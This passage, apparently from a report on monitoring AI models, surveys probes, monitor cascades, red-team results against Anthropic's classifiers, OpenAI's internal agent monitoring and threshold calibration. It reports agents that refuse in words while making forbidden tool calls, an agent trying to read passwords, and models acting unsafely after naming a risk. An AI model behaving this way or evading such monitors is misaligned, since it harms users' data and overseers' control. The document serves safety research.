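In models with weak safety training, including small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and stayed high, at a level comparable to that of models that do refuse. The score then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed piece of text closes the reasoning and the answer begins. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that did well on safety tests, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

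The closing text is the same for every prompt, so something earlier in the reasoning must cause the drop. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they switched off 3% of the heads, harmful prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The information needed to refuse was therefore still in the model, and a few heads were suppressing its effect, which reading the signal with a probe would not show on its own.

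However, the "refusal score" may not measure refusal. The refusals in the training data came from AdvBench and the ordinary answers from UltraChat, so the probe may only have learned to detect dangerous subjects, as Schwarz's probes did. In that case, the high plateau shows that the model was still detecting a dangerous subject, not that it had an internal tendency to refuse.

A trigger would work under either interpretation, but it matters a great deal when the system takes the probe's score. Just before the answer, the score would be low in exactly the cases where the model was about to comply. The system should instead use the score from earlier in the reasoning, or the highest average over a stretch of tokens. Taking a maximum risks false alarms on long chains of reasoning, as it does on long prompts, so the developer would have to set the threshold using chains of realistic length.

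### Reasoning past a warning

Written reasoning sometimes shows how a model goes from recognising a risk to ignoring it. In most of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the reasoning had first identified the risk. In 57 to 59% of these cases across five models, the model then decided that it could answer as long as it added a warning. In 37 to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by assuming that the user was a student. In the remaining 2 to 5%, contradictory instructions confused it.

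When a model answers with a warning, the evidence is usually in its reply as well as its reasoning, so these cases are easy to find. But good answers often contain warnings too. The reply to the daughter should warn her about the double dose, and many answers about medicines, electrical repairs or climbing should also include warnings. A trigger that reacted to every warning would flag a lot of careful, useful advice.

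The same sentence in a model's reasoning can also come before either a refusal or a helpful answer. In one example from *HarmThoughts*, the model remarks that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution. Annotators label this remark "risk acknowledgement" if the model goes on to refuse, and "performative safety" if it goes on to help. A monitor that reads the reasoning as the model writes it cannot determine which label will apply, so it can only use the remark as a trigger to watch what follows.

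*HarmThoughts* also provides evidence that seems to contradict Mao and colleagues. It examines 1,018 reasoning traces from four open-weight models, which others had judged harmful or partly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of the 56,931 sentences by its role. In 70% of the traces with a sentence that carried out part of the harmful task, none of the five sentences before the first such sentence contained a warning, a rationalisation or any other sign that the model was dealing with a risk.

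Both findings could be true, because they cover different stretches of text. Mao and colleagues asked whether the early reasoning identified a risk at all, while *HarmThoughts* looked only at the five sentences before the harm began, in traces that average 56 sentences. A model could mention the danger in its second sentence, spend ten more planning, and then start on the task. The models also differ, and some may recognize risks less often. In either case, a monitor that reads only the latest few sentences will miss many warnings that a monitor reading the whole trace would find.

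Detecting the moment when a model overrides its own warning is harder than detecting harmful reasoning in general. On the traces in *HarmThoughts*, linear probes separated harmful sentences from safe ones with an F1 above 0.85, averaged over the categories. When the probes had to choose among all 16 roles, including "refusal suppression", they scored between 0.46 and 0.50. A small language model trained for the task reached 0.64. These modest scores are a better guide to how a monitor would perform than the directions for "refusal suppression" and "risk acknowledgement" in the activations. Those directions were almost unrelated, which suggests that a probe could tell the two roles apart, but unrelated directions are common among thousands of activations.

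Training can close part of the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. Mao and colleagues kept the part of each reasoning trace where the model recognised the risk, had the model rewrite the later part where it argued the risk away, and trained it on the result. For Qwen3-32B, harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while average performance on reasoning tests fell by less than one point.

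Training of this kind also makes the model refuse in cases where it previously recognised the risk but answered anyway. Harmful answers become rarer, but a larger share of those that remain will involve risks the model did not recognise, which a recognition trigger cannot catch.

### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

A system can check a chatbot's answer and withhold it if it is harmful, but an agent's action may take effect immediately. An agent also produces reasoning, messages to the user and calls to software tools, which may be inconsistent with one another.

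Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as assistants in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Each assistant had simulated tools, some of which gave access to confidential records. The researchers sent requests designed to make the assistants misuse those tools, under system instructions that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. They counted a "GAP" case whenever a model made a forbidden tool call but refused in its final message.

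Even with instructions that stressed safety, there were 219 cases, spread across all six models, in which a model refused a request but still made a forbidden tool call. With instructions that encouraged the use of tools, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In that setting, a monitor that treated a refusal as a sign of safety would have been wrong about four in five of GPT-5.2's refusals.

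Some of these cases may have a milder explanation. The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model may have opened the records, seen what they contained and only then recognised that it should not share them. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made only one forbidden call. This late recognition still keeps the user's data out of the reply, but it does not prevent the access. A trigger that guards an agent's actions therefore has to run before each call rather than at the end of the conversation.

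The GAP count does not measure how often the reasoning named the risk before the forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira define a separate measure for that but report no rate for it. Their closest figure comes from sorting 4,972 unsafe runs by keywords. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs (87%), its reasoning acknowledged the risk before the forbidden call. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to comply. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary, which they did.

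Cartagena and Teixeira call this analysis exploratory. They did not check the keywords against human judgement, and legal terms such as "privilege" may have counted as signs of concern when they were only part of the task. Like the figures from Mao and colleagues, the 87% is a share of unsafe runs only. If that figure is roughly right, a trigger that read Claude's reasoning before each call could have caught most of its forbidden calls.

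### When the agent does not notice

The attacks in *Mind the GAP* were fairly blatant, and several included explicit instructions to ignore the model's rules. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) studied dangers in ordinary work that nobody points out, using 1,249 test cases in which an agent reaches a decision that could go wrong. In one, a user has asked for the computer to shut down at midnight, but a video editor is still running and shows a warning that the user could lose data.

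Each of 20 models wrote a thought and chose an action, and three language models judged the result. They graded the thought on four levels: not recognizing the risk, mentioning it as a plain fact, treating it as a concern, and describing what could happen. Shang and colleagues count the last two levels as awareness of the risk. In half of the cases the agent could safely do what the user asked, and in the other half it had to ask, warn, refuse or suggest something else.

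The published shares for the cases with no safe way to comply are enough to fill in the table's four cells for real models.

| Model | Recognised, safe | Recognised, unsafe | Missed, safe | Missed, unsafe | Unsafe actions after recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 10% | 4% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 13% | 5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 10% | 8% | 30% | 26% |
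| Llama-3.3-70B | 23% | 29% | 6% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 16% | 7% | 64% | 20% |

Recognition predicts behaviour well for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted unsafely about 13% of the time when its reasoning treated the risk as a concern and about 79% of the time when it did not. Recognition is much less predictive for Llama-3.3-70B, which went ahead in more than half of the cases where it had recognised the risk.

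Claude noticed the risk in only 38% of its unsafe actions, so even a monitor that read its reasoning perfectly would have caught only those. Across the 20 models, the share ranged from 9% for GPT-OSS 20B to 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only model above half. The most common way models acted unsafely was to miss the risk entirely and carry out the request.

These shares are much lower than those from Mao and colleagues or from Cartagena and Teixeira, probably because the kind of danger is different. A request for help with a crime is plainly harmful, and safety training covers many such requests. An unsaved video project is a detail of the environment that the agent has to connect to its task. A recognition trigger is therefore likely to catch more of a model's failures on deliberate misuse than on accidents.

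The flags would also take up a lot of reviewers' time. Claude recognised the risk in 79 of every 100 cases and acted unsafely in only ten of those, so about seven out of eight flags would go to decisions it was already handling well. In ordinary work, where most decisions carry no risk, reviewers would also get flags on harmless cases. A system could reduce this load by also checking the proposed action, and calling a reviewer only when the agent names a risk and is about to go ahead anyway.

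The oversight trigger should also count risks that the agent mentions without concern. Reasoning that noted a risk as a plain fact was no safer than reasoning that ignored it, and led to unsafe actions in 75 to 95% of cases. At least 15% of Claude's unsafe actions followed such a mention. In these cases the model failed to judge the danger, but it wrote down the detail a second monitor would need to judge it.

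The recognition labels are the least reliable part of the study. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on the level of recognition. Shang and colleagues checked a panel of five judge models against them, and the panel matched the human label 68% of the time for recognition and 79% of the time for safe and unsafe actions. Differences of a few points between models in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between Claude and the small models is too large for such errors to explain. Models that identify a task as a possible test may also look for hidden dangers more carefully than they would in real use.

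*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different source of danger. The study gave coding agents 263 risky "skills", packages of instructions and code that users download from public marketplaces, and recorded separately whether the agent did something unsafe and whether it warned the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro warned in 20% of cases and acted unsafely in 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned in 80% and acted unsafely in 18%.

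Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, acted unsafely in 21% of cases, although it warned in only 48%. In at least 31% of cases, it avoided the danger without mentioning it. It may have recognised the risk silently or ignored the dangerous part of the skill for some unrelated reason. The missing warning matters because the skill stays installed and a different model might run it later. Liu and colleagues also class an agent as aware but unsafe if it warns only after the damage is done, which is another reason to distinguish early from late recognition.

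### Losing the recognition along with the safe behaviour

A trigger based on recognition would be a useful backstop if models still recognised sensitive inputs when their behaviour got worse. One scenario from Shang and colleagues shows that they may not. A user asks an agent to check a customer file for sensitive data before sending it to an outside marketing agency. The file contains names, personal email addresses and phone numbers. Eight of the nine models shown did not send the file straight away, and all eight described its contents as a concern.

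In a second version, the user gave advance approval to share "standard marketing contact info" and said they would be unavailable. The file was the same, but all nine models now sent it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still raised privacy law in its reasoning before going ahead. Most of the others now followed the user's wording and called the data standard contact information.

A trigger based on the models' reasoning would have caught Claude's decision and missed the other eight. The change in the user's message affected both the models' stated judgement and their actions, so the two failed together. More generally, when Shang and colleagues removed the chance for a person to review an action, 45 of 86 previously safe decisions became unsafe. Across their tests that removed review or increased the number of people affected, the models took 77% of the unsafe actions without recognising the risk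 as a concern.

Permission is sometimes a good reason not to raise a flag, as in authorised security work. In the marketing example, however, the user had approved something narrower than what the file contained, and the models did not compare the two. Checking permission requires examining what it covers, and a model that has already accepted the user's description is poorly suited to do that.

These studies often count a risk as missed when the model only failed to mention it. Shang and colleagues read what the models wrote without being asked about danger, and a direct question might have produced a different answer. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tests three abilities separately: knowing in general that something is risky, identifying the risk in a particular series of actions, and avoiding it when acting. For example, an agent can know that a forced shutdown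 destroys unsaved work and still not think of this when it is about to force one.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe another benchmark, ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In a separate assessment, models recognised their own actions as unethical, with the highest reported rate being 93.5% of cases. This result concerns breaches of rules more than hidden dangers, but it suggests that a well-timed question can prompt a model to give a judgement it did not offer by itself.

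For the pill dispenser, this supports asking the agent a direct question before it releases any tablets, such as whether the log gives any reason to hold them back. The question could help the agent recognise some risks it would otherwise miss, if it had read the log. If it had never opened the log, neither a question nor a probe could recover the double dose from its activations, and only a monitor with its own access to the log could catch the mistake.

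## Combining a cheap signal with stronger monitors

A capable language model is a good monitor, but having it read every conversation is expensive. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a forum digest, notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running that model. A cascade avoids most of this cost by using a cheap monitor, such as a probe, to select which conversations the expensive one reads.

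### The cascade in five steps

1. Score. The cheap monitor gives every conversation a score.
2. Select. A rule picks the conversations that need a closer look, for example all those above a threshold.
3. Send on. A stronger monitor reads the selected conversations and scores them again.
4. Merge. The system combines the two scores, either by averaging them or by keeping only the stronger monitor's.
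5. Act. If the merged score is above a final threshold, the system blocks the reply, calls a person or does whatever else the trigger prescribes.

Suppose a probe for high stakes gives the daughter's question about the heart tablets a score of 0.94, and the system sends it to a misuse classifier, which gives it 0.02. If the system keeps only the classifier's score, nothing happens. If it averages the two, the result is 0.48, just below a threshold of 0.5. Averaging makes little sense here because the two monitors measure different properties. McKenzie and colleagues, who do average scores, state as a condition that both scores should carry information about the same property, on a comparable scale.

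### The million conversations, continued

The monitor in the earlier example flagged 10,790 of a million conversations, and 800 of those were sensitive. Suppose a stronger monitor reads the 10,790 and keeps 90% of the sensitive ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the cheap monitor | 800 | 9,990 | 7% | 80% |
| Still flagged after the stronger monitor | 720 | 500 | 59% | 72% |

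The stronger monitor reads about 1% of the traffic. At five minutes per flag, people could check the remaining 1,220 flags in about 100 hours, compared with 900 hours for the original flags.

The cascade is also more precise than the stronger monitor alone. If that monitor ran on all million conversations with the same error rates, it would catch 900 sensitive ones but also flag 49,950 harmless ones, for a precision below 2%. The cascade flags a harmless conversation only if both monitors misclassify it.

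Adding the stronger monitor lowers recall, because it discards 80 of the sensitive conversations that the first monitor found and can't recover the 200 that the first monitor missed. A company could miss fewer by lowering the first monitor's threshold, but this would take more compute and require the stronger monitor to be stricter. If the first monitor caught 95% of sensitive conversations at a false-positive rate of 20%, the stronger monitor would have to read 200,750 conversations. It would keep 855 sensitive ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so precision would fall back to 8%. To leave only 500 false flags, it would have to keep 0.25% of the harmless conversations it reads instead of 5%.

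### When both monitors make the same mistakes

The 59% figure is correct only if the stronger monitor flags 5% of the 9,990 false alarms, the same rate as for other harmless conversations. The rate is probably higher, because the first monitor selected these conversations for looking dangerous. Many may be legitimate work on dangerous subjects, most of which Schwarz's probes flagged. If the stronger monitor has the same weakness and flags 40% of them, about 4,000 false alarms remain and precision falls to 15%. A developer who measured the 5% on ordinary harmless traffic would not predict this drop, so the rate has to be measured on harmless conversations that the first monitor flagged.

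Shared misses affect the cascade differently, because both monitors must flag a conversation for it to count as caught. The stronger monitor would miss 100 of the 1,000 sensitive conversations if it read them all. If those 100 are all among the 200 that the cheap monitor missed, the stronger monitor flags all 800 it receives, and recall is 80%. If none of them are, it misses 100 of the 800, and recall is 70%. Overlapping misses therefore don't lower recall by themselves, but they limit what the company can gain by sending more conversations to the stronger monitor. If it also read the missing 200, it would catch all of them with no overlap, but only 100 with complete overlap.

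If a company runs a probe and then asks the same model for its own assessment, the two checks will probably share some mistakes, because both depend on how that model processed the conversation. The overlap may be small, since Wang and colleagues' probes failed on prompts that the probed models classified correctly when asked.

### The highest scores or the most doubtful ones

The cascade in the example sends the highest-scoring cases to the stronger monitor. A system can instead send the cases that the first monitor classifies with the least confidence, and use the first monitor's classifications for the rest.

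McKenzie and colleagues took this second approach. They ranked all the texts by probe score and sent the *k*% nearest the median to a language model for scoring. With *k* at 20, these are the texts between the 40th and 60th percentiles. They used the median because their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the point of greatest doubt. For the selected texts, they averaged the language model's score with the probe's. They also tried other ways of selecting texts and of merging scores, such as taking the higher one, but selecting around the median and averaging worked most consistently.

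The cascade beat both the probe and the language model used alone, except when the language model was the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, which used the most compute. The cascade never beat that model, but came close with much less compute. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when it read only the 40% of texts nearest the median as when it read all of them, and the cascade generally reached the same performance with a half to a third of the compute. Even a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which was worse than the probe alone, improved the results when combined with it, so the two must have made partly different mistakes.

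In this form, the rule would work badly on live traffic. Half of the texts in these tests were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the border between high-stakes texts and the rest. In the million conversations, the 800 sensitive ones that the cheap monitor catches all score in the top 1.1%. If the system sent on the 10% nearest the median, the stronger monitor would read 100,000 conversations, nearly all of them plainly harmless, and none of the 10,790 flagged ones. A company would have to move the band up to the scores around its threshold. When sensitive conversations are this rare, even most high-scoring conversations are harmless, so the band would reach almost to the highest scores and the two approaches would select much the same conversations.

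A doubtful score is also no guarantee that a second opinion will help. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, measure the benefit directly. For a text with a known label, they define the value of sending it on as

*v* = (probability the stronger monitor gives the correct label) − (probability the probe gives it).

One of the paper's examples is a radiology report on an injured wrist, labelled low-stakes. The probe gave it a high-stakes score of 0.05, which put 0.95 on the correct label. The stronger monitor gave it a high-stakes score close to 1, so *v* was −0.95. The median rule would have sent the report on and made the verdict worse. In another example, the probe gave a confident low-stakes score to a request for help with damaging someone's car. The stronger monitor correctly classified the request as high-stakes, so *v* was +1, but the median rule would not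 have sent it on because the probe's score was confident.

The correct label isn't available in a live system, so Pona and colleagues trained another probe to predict *v* from the same activations. They tested it on four of the collections that McKenzie and colleagues used. The probes ran on the small Llama-3.2-1B, and Gemma-3-27B was the stronger monitor. When the system could send up to 35% of the texts to the stronger monitor, the new rule beat the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. It can also be applied to each text as it arrives, whereas the median rule requires ranking a whole batch first. These collections were also balanced, so the gain on live traffic could be quite different. A company that replaced its stronger monitor would have to retrain the probe that predicts *v*.

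### A probe in front of Claude

Anthropic has tested a cascade on live traffic. Its constitutional classifiers, trained on data generated from a written set of rules, check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 version required 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successors.

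The old version of the system judged requests and replies separately, so it could pass a reply whose harm was apparent only when read with the request. The team first replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together, which takes 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they then added a language model about a third of the size to screen traffic first. It sent roughly 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier.

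The small model that screens conversations accounts for 77% of the total compute. If the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute per conversation, screening takes 1/3 and the second stage takes 1/10 on average. Screening with a probe instead removes nearly all of the screening compute.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long list. The probe scores each token as Claude writes, so the system can stop a reply partway through. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Kramár and colleagues similarly used windows of ten tokens for Gemini.

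The labels raised a harder problem, because each one covered a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. The team therefore weighted the penalty at each token by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, before σ converts it to a probability. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still earns a heavy penalty. Both the averaging and the weighting improved the results, and the probe worked best with both.

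To compare monitors, the team used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers who were paid to look for ways past the safeguards and had not contributed to the training data. The team set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than the small language model that had done the screening, and almost as well as the larger classifier, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

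The probe also made different mistakes from the language-model classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly two monitors rank the same attacks, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the probe and the larger classifier was lower than between the two language-model classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. A low correlation could just mean that the probe's scores are noisy, but averaging the monitors' scores gave better evidence. The probe and the larger classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and clearly more than the two language-model classifiers did together, although that pair takes more compute to run. The probe would not have helped this much if it had added only noise. The team chose the weights for each average on the test data, which makes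 the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and larger classifier.

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends on any that score above a threshold. The classifier then reads the exchange, and the system computes

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −4, the combined score is −0.7, a probability of 0.33, so the classifier score outweighs a moderately confident probe score. With the same classifier score and a probe score of 5, the combined score is 0.95, a probability of 0.72, so the probe score outweighs the classifier score.

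Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The system recorded which requests it would have refused, but did not refuse them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the classifier stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent on.

Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of them, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

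| System | Compute, relative to the old design | Serious weaknesses / attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then classifier | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

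The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute and an eighth of the earlier cascade's. The probe accounts for less of the fall in refusals than of this reduction in compute. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073%, and the cascade of two language models refused less than the final system does.

The red-team rates are harder to interpret because the counts are small. If the final system were as weak as the earlier cascade, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even at the old design's rate, they would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the payments to red-teamers also changed between rounds, and the versions protected different Claude models. The rates are good evidence that the probe did not make the system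 much weaker, but only slight evidence that it made the system stronger.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a single method that worked on all eight questions. The paid red-teamers had found no such method against the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools, so someone could also find one against the final system.

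### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI monitors its internal agents mainly out of concern for what the model does rather than what a user asks for. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that in March 2026 a single model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and passed suspicious cases to people.

By late October OpenAI had a cascade of monitors. It lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a fourth layer of automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to SecurityWeek, the activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Automated investigators then examine the reasoning and tool use behind any anomaly for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards.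 Urgent alerts page the security staff.

A reviewer that starts after the session ends can only identify what went wrong. OpenAI says its new system is meant to let people step in before an incident grows, so the first signal has to come while the agent is still working. SecurityWeek describes the system's compute cost as substantial. Probes alone would add little to it, so most of it presumably comes from the models that investigate.

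Every extra layer can also miss a real incident. If each of the four automated layers passed on 95% of the real incidents that reached it, independently of the others, 81% would reach a person. At 90% per layer, 66% would. A layer that re-judges the case is therefore more useful if it can gather evidence the previous layer didn't have, as an investigating agent can, than if it rereads the same transcript more strictly.

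OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers attack it, and audits current internal traffic. These methods find different failures. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover only what somebody has already noticed or thought of. An audit can find misses that nobody expected, though it may have to cover a great many sessions to find one.

As with the maximum-based probes for Gemini, a monitor that checks every token has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer session. Neighbouring tokens tend to trigger it together, so a developer can't calculate the right threshold from the error rate per token and has to choose it by testing on whole sessions.

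### A threshold with a guarantee

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that does this, called CRC after conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate within a set limit. After each step of an output, another model gives a safety score, where a low score means danger. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, λ. A harmless conversation counts as a false alarm if its score falls below λ at any step, so only its lowest score matters.

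The developer collects *n* harmless conversations and picks a limit, ε, for the false-positive rate. If *R*(λ) is the share of the *n* that a threshold would wrongly flag, the method chooses the largest λ for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) *R*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

When the threshold flags *k* of the *n* conversations, this simplifies to (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε. With 1,000 conversations and a limit ε of 1%, *k* can be at most 9, whereas the simpler rule of flagging exactly 1% would allow 10.

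The extra 1 counts the next conversation, which the developer hasn't seen. Suppose it is harmless and comes from the same source as the other 1,000. If someone sorted all 1,001 by their lowest scores, the new one would be equally likely to land in any position. With nine false alarms allowed, it sets off the monitor only if it lands in the bottom ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. The argument works for any score, however badly calibrated, but the developer needs at least 99 harmless conversations to find a useful threshold that meets a 1% limit. With exactly 99, the developer can allow no false alarms among them.

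The guarantee holds on average over the sets of conversations the developer might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for any one set can exceed the limit. With 1,000 conversations and nine allowed false alarms, it would exceed 1% about 46% of the time, though usually not by much. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which the developer chooses how confident to be that the limit holds for the set actually used. At 90% confidence, their formula would allow only four false alarms in the 1,000, and the developer would need at least 230 conversations to set any threshold. Because it allows fewer false alarms, the stricter version also catches fewer unsafe outputs.

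The same method can limit misses instead, but the developer then needs labelled sensitive conversations, at least 19 to keep the average miss rate within 5%. If one conversation in 1,000 is sensitive, people would have to label about 19,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many. A threshold that meets the limit on misses may also raise far too many false alarms.

In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, the CRC monitor kept its false alarms within the chosen limits. Its detection rate depended on the score it was given. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, it used a small model fine-tuned on similar data and caught nearly all the harmful outputs. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard supplied the score, it caught less than 80%. The guarantee on false alarms was the same in both cases. It would also hold for a monitor that scored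 conversations at random, which would catch only about 1% of the harmful ones at a limit of 1%.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probability the model gave to the least likely token in each step of a mathematical solution. With the false alarm rate limited to 30%, this caught about half of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions, while a separate model trained to check mathematics caught more than 90%. A trained probe might do much better because it uses far more of what the model computes, but this result shows that a signal from inside the model isn't necessarily a good one.

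All of these guarantees require live conversations to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new product or a model update can change that, and an attacker who adapts to the monitor will change it deliberately. The developer also has to choose the right unit for counting alarms, such as a conversation or a customer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines this unit in its tests of activation monitors, and fixes the threshold before checking how well it transfers. If errors are independent, a false-alarm limit of 1% per conversation gives a customer with 100 harmless conversations a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

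A cascade needs more careful calibration, because its first stage determines which conversations reach the second. If the developer changes the probe's threshold, different conversations reach the classifier, and a limit calibrated on the previous ones no longer applies. Pona and colleagues instead guarantee a property of the whole cascade. In one mode, they limit the share of conversations that the system sends on, with 90% confidence in their experiments, so a company can predict its bill. In the other, they limit the cascade's overall error rate, and the method returns no threshold if none can meet the limit. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a related method for calibrating a loss across a whole system that routes queries between small and large models.

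To limit the rate of false alarms, a developer could fix the probe's threshold, run harmless conversations through the entire cascade and apply the CRC formula to the merged scores. To guarantee a rate as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic measured, even on average, the developer would need at least 1,999 harmless conversations. With only 1,999, the final threshold would have to be set so that none of them were flagged.

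## What happens when an input is flagged

How accurate a flag must be depends on what the system does with it. Suppose that acting on a sensitive conversation prevents harm worth *b*, and that acting on a harmless one costs *c*. If *P* is the probability that a flagged conversation is sensitive, acting is worthwhile when *Pb* is greater than (1 − *P*)*c*, which means when

*P* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

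In the million-conversation example, the lightweight monitor flagged about 12.5 harmless conversations for each sensitive one. Blocking them all would be worthwhile only if stopping one harmful answer mattered more than withholding 12.5 harmless ones. That is true for help with a biological weapon but not for most minor policy violations. A milder action has a smaller *c*, so a less reliable flag is enough to justify it.

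| Action | Cost of a false alarm | When the signal must arrive | False alarms it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Some privacy | Before the system deletes the conversation | Many, perhaps 20% of harmless traffic |
| Group flags by account | Staff time, if an account stands out | Within a day or so | About 1%, if the errors are random |
| Human review | Minutes of work, and a stranger reads the conversation | Within hours or days, or minutes if an agent is still acting | As many as the staff can read |
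| Hand the request to another model | A weaker, slower or different answer | Before the user sees the reply | A few percent of sessions |
| Block | No answer | Before the user sees the reply | Well under 1% |

The last column gives rough magnitudes. A company that fears a catastrophe will accept more false alarms at every level.

### From logging to blocking

Logging a flag does not change the answer the user receives. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts and replies it does not store. But logging can still reduce users' privacy if a flag changes how long the company keeps the conversation or who may read it. If every flag extended storage and a monitor flagged 20% of harmless traffic, the company would keep that traffic past its normal deletion date.

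Grouping flags by account, as Anthropic does overnight with Claude's self-assessments, makes a mediocre monitor more useful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer with 1,000 harmless conversations gets ten false flags on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 25 or more is about 1 in 20,000, so an account with 25 flags is worth reviewing. In practice, though, the errors are often related. A firm that tests its clients' network security sends similar requests all day, and a monitor that wrongly flags one will probably flag hundreds, making the account look like it has a pattern of misuse.

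Human review is limited by staff time. At five minutes per flag, one person can review about 100 in a working day. Flags can wait overnight if the aim is to close abusive accounts, but an agent that is about to delete files has to pause until someone reviews the flag. The alert may also go to someone outside the company. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI (2025) announced that parents who link their account to their teenager's would be notified when the system detects acute distress. A false alarm of this kind takes none of OpenAI's time but may damage trust within the family.

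Handing a request to a fallback model requires as fast a signal as blocking it, but the effect on the user is very different. If a monitor wrongly flagged the daughter's question about the heart tablets, a block would leave her without an answer, while a fallback model could still tell her to hold back the evening dose and ring a doctor. Anthropic tested a probe-and-classifier cascade for weapons-related requests that would have refused only 0.05% of traffic, but the company has accepted far more frequent fallbacks.

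### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic describes Fable's new classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and stop Fable from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Another classifier covers some work on building frontier language models. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

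The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so something the user never typed can trigger a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, flagged requests are blocked by default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that developers receive a refusal with a reason and can set up a fallback.

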